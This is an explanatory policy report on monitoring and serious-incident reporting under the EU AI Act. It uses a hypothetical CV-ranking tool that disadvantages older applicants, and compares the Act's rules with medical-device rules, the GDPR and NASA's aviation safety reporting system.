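The provider already has the CVs and rankings for the 200 employers on its servers, but it may not be allowed to use them for monitoring. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, a company that hosts such a tool normally handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf and must follow the employer's instructions. It needs its own legal basis to analyse the data for its own purposes.

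Article 72 might supply a legal basis for processing personal data, since the GDPR allows companies to process such data when a legal obligation makes it necessary. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has accepted this argument for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) acknowledge that the DSA's duty to protect minors can be such a basis. The company must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate.

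The same reasoning should cover a provider that counts shortlisted applicants by age. Keeping every CV indefinitely in case it proves useful would be much harder to justify. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR's rules in place, and Article 72 is vague about what monitoring requires, which makes it harder to prove that the data is necessary. In January 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, announced joint guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, due later that year. In June, *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a first draft could come soon.

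The provider can avoid much of the problem by collecting totals instead of CVs. Each week, an employer could send the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each age group, along with the version of the tool. Weekly totals are safer than daily ones. If only one person over 50 applied on Tuesday and nobody over 50 was shortlisted, anyone who knew about the application would know the result.

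Some CVs give a date of birth, but for others the employer has to estimate the applicant's age from graduation dates. If the estimates put one person in ten from each group in the wrong group, the measured gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, and the provider needs about 2,260 people per group. With pooled data, reaching that number takes less than a day longer.

Pooling data on ethnicity is more difficult because Article 4a, which allows the use of sensitive data to find bias, bars other parties from receiving or accessing that data. An employer that relied on the article could check its own shortlists for ethnic bias, but could not send individual records to the provider. It could send totals only if they were large enough not to identify anyone. The article also does not require employers to check. Pooling therefore works best for age, where the law is less strict, and worst for some of the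 characteristics that most need protection.

The 100 employers that run the tool themselves can decline to send the provider any data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, which does not clearly oblige them to hand over statistics. Article 25(4) requires the provider to have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs, but the Act has no matching rule for the provider's customers. The provider therefore has to put reporting into its sales contracts, and a large employer may refuse, either for security reasons or to avoid creating a record that a rejected applicant could later use in court.

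These refusals matter mainly when a fault exists only on the employers' own servers, for instance because of an old version or a local document program, since the provider can detect a fault that affects everyone from the 200 hosted employers in a day and a half. The provider could build the weekly count into the software and show it to each employer, but unless someone combined the counts, each employer would still have to wait 290 days.

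### What monitoring has found in practice

Hospitals usually learn within days whether a model's prediction was right. Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, independent evaluations found that this version performed poorly.

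Those evaluations measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. On this measure, chance gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83. Because the product was useful in one place and no better than chance in another, a hospital could have learned little about its own patients from a single average supplied by the provider.

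Epic has since replaced that version with a second one, released in November 2022, that trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The scores were much better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but still varied considerably between institutions, and many of the alerts were false.

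A model can score well and still give frequent false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose five patients in 100 develop sepsis, and a model flags four of them along with 15 of the other 95. It catches most of the cases, but only four of its 19 alerts are correct. A provider that monitored only the share of cases caught could miss that nurses had started to ignore the alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. These hospitals are outside the AI Act, but unlike employers, they could check the predictions against what happened to the patients.

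Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models also monitor them inconsistently, according to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). It describes monitoring that combines data on how companies integrate a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. It finds that developers rarely standardise these practices and that privacy questions remain open.

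Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined how 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 came to light. They selected the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Internal monitoring had detected 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had exposed the rest.

They also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a program classified the incidents partly by how they were detected, so internal detection itself counted towards compliance. The 5% figure is more informative, but it covers only failures that became public. A fault that a company noticed and quickly repaired would probably not be in the database.

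## Which incidents must be reported, by whom and how fast?

Once the provider finds that its CV-ranking tool shortlists fewer applicants over 50, it has to decide whether to tell the authorities. Article 73 requires a report only for a "serious incident", which the Act defines by the harm it leads to, so the provider does not have to report a fault that has harmed nobody.

Article 73 required the Commission to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September with a reporting template. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and in May its consultation page still offered only the drafts. Parts of the draft guidance are unfinished. The sentence on when to involve a notified body stops at a colon, and the example for medical devices is three dots in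 brackets. Even a final version would not bind a court, but the draft is the best available indication of how the Commission reads the Act.

### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, lists the harms that make an incident serious:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
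- serious harm to property or the environment

In its draft, the Commission counts a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, a serious psychological disease and a temporary impairment as serious harm to health. It also counts medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening or impairing injury. If monitoring software misses a patient's decline and surgeons operate just in time, the operation itself is a reportable harm.

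The threshold is higher for critical infrastructure, where the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include having to rebuild physical structures, permanently losing records, and losing a power substation that takes years to replace. The provider of grid software would not have to report a one-night citywide power cut unless it also caused another listed harm, such as a death.

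The Commission considers damage to property serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. For damage to the environment, it uses criteria from EU environmental law, such as how far the damage extends and whether it is reversible.

Fundamental rights are the hardest category, and the one that matters for recruitment. The Act requires the other three harms to be "serious" but doesn't say this about infringements of fundamental rights, so on a literal reading, unlawfully rejecting one candidate is enough to require a report. The Commission, however, wants providers to report only infringements that significantly interfere, "on a large scale", with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

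The Commission's reading is sensible policy but hard to reconcile with the text. It also leaves "large scale" undefined. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), from a trade association for banks and other financial firms, points out that other parts of the draft seem to cover single incidents. One of the Commission's examples of causation does involve a single person who is refused a loan. AFME asked for an objective criterion, like the 5% threshold for property. Without one, a provider cannot tell whether 50 rejected applicants would count as "large scale" or whether it would take 5,000.

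### What "directly or indirectly" covers

The harm must result from an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system. The Commission treats a system as malfunctioning if it does not work as intended or performs worse than its technical documentation states. The Commission's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime.

AI systems often cause harm through a person's decision, and the word "indirectly" covers these cases. The Commission counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened without it, even if a doctor relied on the faulty scan analysis or an employer chose whom to interview. It excludes harm from users' unexpected errors but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider can foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top of a ranked list, but can hardly foresee that an employer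 will use the ranking to decide whom to dismiss.

This test works well for a misread scan but poorly for a change in rates. About one in 21 of the older applicants whom the updated CV tool rejects would have had a place before the update, so for any given applicant the update probably made no difference. A provider could therefore deny causation for each applicant in turn, even though 60 people a day lose their place because of the update. The test makes sense here only if the provider applies it to the whole group. The provider can also run the old version on the same CVs to identify the people who lost out.

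### The deadlines

| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms a shared interest of people in several member states.

The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are outer limits. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act generally requires a provider to report immediately after it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident and don't pause while it investigates, so it may have to report before it has found the cause.

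Article 73(5) lets a provider submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline, but a complete report must follow. The Commission recommends starting with an incomplete report if, for example, nobody can tell within two days whether damage to a power station is irreversible.

A 1971 EU regulation on time limits can also give providers more time, because any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. A provider that learns of a widespread infringement on a Friday evening normally has until the end of Tuesday to report it.

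Neither the Act nor the draft defines when a provider becomes "aware". The European Data Protection Board, which faced the same question under the GDPR, considers a company aware of a data breach once the company is reasonably certain that one has occurred. By that standard, a single statistical alarm for the CV tool might not start the reporting period, but an alarm that the provider had confirmed with the old version would.

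Article 73 also refers to when the deployer becomes aware, "where applicable". More plausibly, this covers cases in which the deployer has to file the report itself, but it could also mean that the provider's clock starts when a deployer such as an employer notices a problem, even if the employer tells nobody. The Commission does not settle the point. It mentions only the provider's awareness when it lists the three deadlines, but writes "provider/deployer" in a passage on critical infrastructure.

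The report goes to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know exactly where that was, the report goes to the authority where the deployer's business is located. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to it instead.

### What deployers must do

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

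If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The Commission would treat a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. A small employer whose software supplier closes for Christmas could then have to report the incident, investigate it and assess the risk without being able to examine the system's internal workings.

A deployer that takes 24 hours to contact the provider and waits another 24 for an answer has used up the shortest deadline, which is two days. Article 73 gives it no extra time when the provider does not reply. A careful deployer would contact the provider and prepare its own first report at the same time.

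AFME objected that deployers get 24 hours to report while providers get up to 15 days. The difference is easier to defend than AFME suggests, because the deployer only passes on what it has seen, while the provider has to look for a cause. AFME has a stronger case for clearer rules on when the deployer takes over reporting. It also proposed that deployers should not have to report an incident if the provider does. That would save paperwork, but authorities would lose an independent account of what happened.

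### Medical devices

Article 73(10) narrows the duty for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. Their providers report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, and report deaths and injuries under the Medical Device Regulation. If software misses a tumour and the patient dies, the provider reports the death under that regulation. If the software misses tumours more often in women because its training data came mostly from men, the provider may also have to file an Article 73 report. It sends that report to an authority the member state chose for this purpose.

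The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, uses the same three periods but applies them to different events. A manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two for a serious public health threat. The AI Act would allow 15 days for such a deterioration.

The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation differ more in how they define a serious incident than in their deadlines. The Medical Device Regulation includes incidents that "might have led" to a death or a serious deterioration in health, so manufacturers must report some near misses. The AI Act covers only incidents that lead to harm.

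### Overlap with other reporting laws

Several other EU laws require reports about failures in digital systems, usually much sooner than the AI Act does.

| Law | Event | First report |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, on cybersecurity in important sectors | Significant incident | Within 24 hours |
| DORA, on digital resilience in finance | Major IT incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware |
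| Cyber Resilience Act, on digital products | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Within 24 hours |
| GDPR, on personal data | Personal data breach | Within 72 hours |

One event can trigger several reporting duties. Suppose a bank runs the ranking tool on its own servers, and an intruder uses a flaw in the tool to steal applicants' CVs and change how it scores people. The bank may have to notify its data protection authority and its financial supervisor. The provider may have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, a duty that began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If the altered scores discriminate against a group of applicants, an Article 73 report could also be required.

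Article 73(9) removes some of this duplication for Annex III systems. If the provider is subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The exemption does not cover Annex I products such as lifts and toys, whose manufacturers may have to report the same incident twice. The Commission promised to explain that overlap later. Its draft still lists machinery among these products, although the Omnibus has since moved it out of the group.

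The exemption in Article 73(9) depends on whether the provider is subject to the other law, but the European Commission's draft guidance applies it to whole sectors, including energy and water supply. Suppose a small software company sells a system for balancing electricity loads. The grid operator that buys it is subject to NIS2, but the company may not be. If it isn't, and the system wrecks a substation, the Act's wording requires the company to report the incident within two days. On the sector-wide reading, only the operator has to report, under NIS2. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat such a disruption as a serious incident once they learn that the operator has reported it. The Commission will have to resolve this inconsistency in the final guidance.

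AFME wants to go further with a "report once" principle, so that a report under DORA, the GDPR or the Cyber Resilience Act would always replace an AI Act report, even for fundamental-rights incidents. It said it could not identify any incident that these laws don't cover, apart from fundamental-rights cases, and that reporting those would duplicate GDPR reports.

The CV tool is a counterexample. Under the GDPR, companies must report security breaches that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, but the tool ranks older people lower without any such breach. AFME's exemption would remove the reports that existing law is least likely to produce.

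The draft template is more modest. It has five sections, starting with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes a field for listing reports made under other laws. AFME suggested adding the reference number of any GDPR report, so that authorities could match the two reports. It also suggested a secure way to attach logs and model versions. These additions would reduce confusion, but all the same reports would still be required.

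In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports, in a separate bill on data and cybersecurity law. A company would file once, through a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which would forward the information to the right authorities. The proposal covered reports required by NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, but not those required by Article 73. The AI Omnibus (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) neither creates such a portal nor amends Article 73. Unless the final version of the other bill covers Article 73, providers will have to report AI incidents separately.

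### Is the age gap a serious incident?

Whether the CV tool has malfunctioned depends partly on its documentation. If the provider recorded equal shortlisting rates before release, the fall to 16% departs from the stated performance. If it documented only that the older group's rate would stay at least four-fifths of the younger group's, the tool still meets that limit, and the provider can argue that nothing has malfunctioned. That argument is weak, since the provider did not intend the fall and "unexpected system behaviour" is also on the Commission's list.

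It is harder to decide whether the gap infringes a fundamental right. EU law prohibits age discrimination in recruitment, including neutral-looking criteria that put older people at a particular disadvantage. But an employer may justify such a criterion if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. If the new version does match applicants to jobs more accurately, some employers might succeed with that defence. The provider would have to judge within days whether its customers had broken the law.

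Few applicants are affected at any one employer, but 900 people lose their place in 15 days across all 300 employers. AFME noted that it is unclear whether the large-scale test also applies to deployers. If each employer had to apply the test to its own applicants, none would ever identify a serious incident. The sensible approach is to count everyone affected by the same fault in the same system. On that basis, the provider should treat this as a serious incident unless there is a good justification for the gap. AFME submitted a very similar case as an example for the guidance, in which an update makes a recruitment system repeatedly reject members of one group.

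The provider will probably notice first, if it compares age groups. Using only the 200 employers on its servers and the strict test that rarely gives false alarms, it would have enough data on the fourth day after the update. If it left the update in place and reported 15 days later, on day 19, about 1,140 people would have lost a place by then. With the two-day limit, it would report on day 6, after about 360 people had lost a place.

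Which limit applies depends on how Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement. The definition covers an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people living in at least two member states other than the one where the act originated or where the provider is based (or the deployer, if the deployer is responsible). It also covers unlawful acts with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states.

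The provider's update could be a widespread infringement, even though the employers, who choose whom to hire, are the ones who break discrimination law. The 300 employers are separate operators, and each may recruit only in its own country, so their infringements taken alone would be local. The update, however, is a single act with effects in several countries, and it may itself have put the tool in breach of the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission reads "act or omission" widely, to include anything causally related to the system. Older applicants' interest in equal treatment also fits the Commission's description of a collective interest as one shared by a group, although the Commission's own examples are public health, the environment and democratic institutions.

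Use in several member states therefore does not automatically trigger the two-day limit, but the limit probably applies in this case if applicants in at least two countries besides the provider's own are affected. A prudent provider would send a short first report to the authority in every country concerned within two days and finish the legal analysis afterwards.

### Near misses and the case for a high threshold

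A near miss is an event that could have caused a listed harm but did not. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a nurse notices before anyone acts on it. Article 73 does not require the provider to report this, even if the same error could kill a patient in another hospital.

Near misses matter because they are more frequent than accidents and often have the same causes. If a fault occurs once a week across all hospitals and staff catch it 19 times out of 20, the first harm will come after about 20 weeks on average. A near-miss report could reveal the fault in the first week. EU aviation law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report many events that could have endangered an aircraft. NIS2 covers incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption. The AI Act's definition of a widespread infringement also includes acts that are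 only likely to cause harm. But the Commission would require a report only if the event is also a serious incident, which would exclude most of these acts.

The main argument for the high threshold is that it limits the volume of reports. The European Commission argues that without a filter, authorities would receive information that requires no action. If the CV tool misread 1% of at least 3,000 applications a day, that one product would have at least roughly 11,000 malfunctions a year. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of each notification, and important reports could easily get lost.

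Industry groups also worry about the burden on companies. BSA (2025), which represents software makers, asked the Commission to keep the definition of "serious incident" proportionate and to align the reporting duty with existing EU rules. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised the definition's vague terms. Even with a high threshold, a provider that cannot tell what "large scale" means may report too much out of caution, or too little.

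These arguments justify a high threshold for urgent, individual reports, but they are much weaker against any reporting of near misses, which providers could summarise every few months. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must similarly report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious on their own, if the increase could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must set out in advance how they will detect such an increase.

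A similar duty to report trends would suit the CV tool better than the present definition, because it would give the provider a fixed test and a fixed date for applying it. The harm in the example is a small difference in rates, with no moment at which something visibly breaks. A slower decline would be even harder to report. If the older applicants' rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point each month, it would take 40 months to reach 16%, and the provider would have no obvious date on which it became aware of an incident. A gap that existed from the start might never count as an incident, because the European Commission describes one as an unplanned "deviation" in performance.

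It would still depend on companies reporting themselves, and Mumtaz and colleagues found that internal monitoring had detected few of the AI failures they examined. The deadlines in Article 73 start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never compares results across age groups may never have to report.

A provider that finds a problem has mixed incentives to report it. Failing to report a serious incident can lead to a heavy fine. But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) warns that reports often lead to regulatory measures, which can include a recall, and that affected users may sue. In a discrimination case, reporting would also give authorities evidence against the provider's own customers, who also have little reason to report the incident.

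## What can authorities do with a report, and what would a dedicated incident office add?

After the provider of the CV-ranking tool reports the age gap, the market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under Article 73(8). These measures come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. If a product presents a serious risk that no other means would remove, the authority must order its withdrawal or recall, or ban its sale.

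A week is long enough to decide whether there is an emergency, but usually too short to find the cause. If the provider reports six days after the update and leaves the update in place, about 780 older applicants will have lost a place by the time the authority's week is over. The authority may also decide not to act yet. Article 73(11) allows for this by requiring national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

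If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. For the CV tool, this may be the most useful step in the first week, because an equality body knows how courts have judged hiring criteria that disadvantage older people, while a product regulator may never have dealt with such a case.

### Ordering a correction

A report can also lead to a full investigation under Article 79, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act website (*Article 79*). If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the powers it can use, including remote monitoring and access to documentation, data sets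 and source code. An authority could obtain the old and new versions of the CV tool and run both on the CVs that the provider used before release.

If the authority finds that the system does not comply, it must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days away, or less if product law sets a shorter limit. Fifteen working days is about three weeks, long enough for another 1,260 older applicants to lose a place. The period starts only when the authority gives the order, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first, so a slow authority could take months to finish it.

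The provider has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so an order from one country can get the tool fixed for all 300 employers. But if the provider refuses, that country's authority can ban the tool only in its own country. If 30 of the employers are there, the other 270 could go on using the tool, and 54 people a day would still lose a place.

The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to the ban. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must make sure that appropriate restrictions follow in their own countries. An objection starts the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81. The Commission consults the authority and the provider, and has six months from the original notification to decide whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country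 must lift its ban. If the Commission finds that the fault lies in a harmonised standard, it starts the EU procedure for challenging that standard, according to the text of Article 81 on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU laws.

Six months at 54 people a day comes to almost 10,000 applicants. Other authorities can investigate sooner, and most providers would probably fix a tool that one country had banned. But the procedure gives a provider that wants to fight the ban plenty of time.

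### Systems that comply but are still dangerous

If the provider of the CV tool documented the four-fifths threshold before release, it might argue that it has broken no rule. An authority could reply that the threshold was inappropriate, but the dispute might take a long time to settle.

Under Article 82, an authority can order a correction to a high-risk system even if the system complies with the Act. The authority must first evaluate the system, consult the relevant fundamental-rights body, and find that the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It chooses the deadline for the correction, because the 15-day maximum in Article 79 does not apply. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

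Any set of rules written before release will miss some dangers. Without Article 82, an authority that found one would have to either leave the system alone or invent a breach. A company could reasonably complain that the article makes compliance less valuable, since it can follow every rule and still receive an order.

### What equality bodies can see

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation created under the AI Act. The original article let them request it themselves, but the Omnibus now requires them to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary and respond without undue delay. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, Article 77(3) lets the bodies ask the authority to organise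 a technical test.

The new route spares companies from answering the same question several times. But it makes equality bodies dependent on an authority that some countries have been slow to appoint, and without one they would have nobody to ask. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 member states had named their fundamental-rights bodies by June 2026, but six had not designated any authority to supervise AI systems.

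### Reports that go to the AI Office

Most incident reports go to national authorities, but under Article 75(1a), reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to the AI Office. This would apply to the CV tool if the provider had built it on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group.

Even when the model and the system come from the same group, national authorities still supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

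The AI Office must promptly pass on the relevant information, but only to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the provider is in Ireland and the rejected applicants are in Spain and Poland, Article 75(1a) guarantees the information only to the Irish authority. This is a strange choice, because under the ordinary rule the provider would have reported directly to Spain and Poland. The AI Office can share the information more widely, but the article does not require it to.

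The Spanish authority might hear about the problem from a Spanish employer, because employers that only use the tool remain under national supervision. But it cannot order the provider to fix the tool, because only the AI Office supervises the provider. Under Article 75(2a), the Spanish authority can ask the AI Office to step in by sending a reasoned request through Spain's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it intends to use its powers. If the update stayed in use for the full four months, about 7,200 more people would lose a place before the Spanish authority had an answer.

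Article 75a(2) contains a simpler version of the same request, which requires only a "reason to suspect" a breach and does not mention the contact point or the four months. The legislators do not explain how the two versions relate, and an authority in a hurry would be wise to cite both.

The AI Office has stronger and more detailed powers than it had before the Omnibus. During an inspection, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may need a court's authorisation, and national authorities must help if the company resists. The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it and preserve data, including logs that might otherwise be deleted after six months.

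A company can avoid a finding of non-compliance by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. Otherwise, the AI Office may fine the company after giving it the preliminary findings. To force a company to cooperate or correct its system, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, the maximum would be €50,000 a day.

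The fine for failing to report an incident also depends on who supervises the provider. Article 99(4), which sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, does not list Article 73 among the duties it covers. For a provider under national supervision, national law therefore largely determines the fine. The AI Office can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for a breach of any applicable provision, including those the article does not list.

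### How many authorities are ready

Member states need working authorities by December 2027, when incident reports for systems like the CV tool will in practice start arriving. The Future of Life Institute checked national laws and notifications to the European Commission. On 17 June 2026, it counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. Another 12 had taken partial steps, such as publishing a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

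Germany's implementing law came into force on 29 July 2026 and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*. That would bring the count from nine to ten, but Denmark, one of the original nine, is a doubtful case. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the newspaper B.T., reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor, although a Danish law of 2025 names three authorities. This suggests that a country can name authorities in law before people have anywhere to complain.

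In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries and found that two-thirds of the countries had chosen to divide the work among existing regulators. Some of the structures are still only planned. Cabas Arráiz counts Austria and Belgium among the countries with a central authority, though neither had appointed one in June. Ireland has designated 15 market surveillance authorities. A medicines regulator already understands hospitals, which helps with diagnostic software, but 15 authorities will struggle to each hire a team that can test an AI model.

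Article 70 requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and funding, but there does not appear to be a public EU-wide count of how many people these authorities employ. A small authority can call on the Act's scientific panel of independent experts for a fee.

More is known about the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a *New York Times* figure of about 40 people in its AI safety unit that autumn. Neither figure covers the whole AI Office. Much of these units' work concerns general-purpose models, so few of their staff will be free to investigate a recruitment tool. In the Omnibus, the legislators promised the AI Office adequate resources but left the amount to the normal budget process.

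### Proposals for an incident office

Under the Act, the provider investigates the cause of a serious incident and the authority checks whether the system complies. Near misses usually go unreported. The Act does not require anyone to compare incidents across countries for common causes, or to publish the findings. The Commission receives notifications from every country, but Article 73 does not specify what it should do with them.

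Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a way to fill similar gaps in the United States in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They proposed that existing government agencies collect mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports and reports from the public, all in a common format. They also recommended an independent agency to investigate incidents whose causes would otherwise remain unclear. Their CSET follow-up, *AI Incidents* (2025), sets out what a mandatory report should contain, including the harm, the people affected, the circumstances and technical data about the system.

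In *AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, Tommy Shaffer Shane explained that UK regulators each collect some incidents in their own sectors, but the government department responsible for AI has no central, up-to-date picture. Shane recommended that public bodies first report failures in their own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. Regulators and experts would identify the most worrying gaps in existing reporting. The department would then build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

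*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries to set out the choices a government has to make, but it does not propose a single office. The choices include who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report is made. These choices affect one another. For example, compulsory reporting works only if somebody can punish failures to report, while a voluntary system needs to give people a reason to report.

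The AI Act gives companies only a weak reason to report more than they must. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but an authority can still use a report as the starting point for a fine. Authorities must take into account that a company reported a breach, which may reduce the fine but does not rule one out. EU whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports a breach from retaliation by the employer, but the Future of Life Institute asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

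### How NASA's reporting system works

The best-known office that receives reports but cannot punish anyone is in aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

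The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because it knew aviation but had no power over pilots. The FAA still pays for most of the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

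Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report any situation they think endangered safety. NASA's analysts read the report, may call the reporter with questions, and then remove names and other identifying details. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which also serves as proof of filing.

Reporters have two further protections. US regulations forbid the FAA from using the reports as evidence in enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days, though it can still record the violation. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no violation in the previous five years.

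NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year, or about 400 each working day. Analysts screen all of them but study only some in depth. NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and unverified, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an event occurs. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that pilots there have started reporting more.

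NASA also does not investigate crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board does that, and has no power to fine airlines or suspend licences either. US aviation therefore keeps collecting near misses, investigating accidents and punishing violations in three separate organisations. The AI proposals divide the work differently:

| | AI Act | CSET | CLTR | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
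| Who reports | Providers, and deployers in some cases | Organisations with a legal duty, volunteers and the public | Public bodies first, then others where there are gaps | People who work in or use aviation |
| Who receives reports | National authorities or the AI Office | Existing government agencies | A government department | NASA |
| Can the recipient punish? | Yes | Some agencies could | Regulators would keep that power | No |
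| Who investigates causes? | Mainly the provider | An independent agency | The department | A separate board, for accidents |

### Would this work for AI?

NASA's approach would suit a nurse who notices that an AI system has wrongly classified a patient as low-risk. The nurse knows that the error could have been fatal and may worry about being blamed for it. A confidential channel could collect such near misses from many hospitals and reveal that a product keeps making the same mistake.

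It would work less well for the CV tool, because protection from punishment only helps people report problems they can see. A pilot notices when the plane is at the wrong altitude, but a recruiter has no way of seeing that a shortlist contains slightly too few people over 50.

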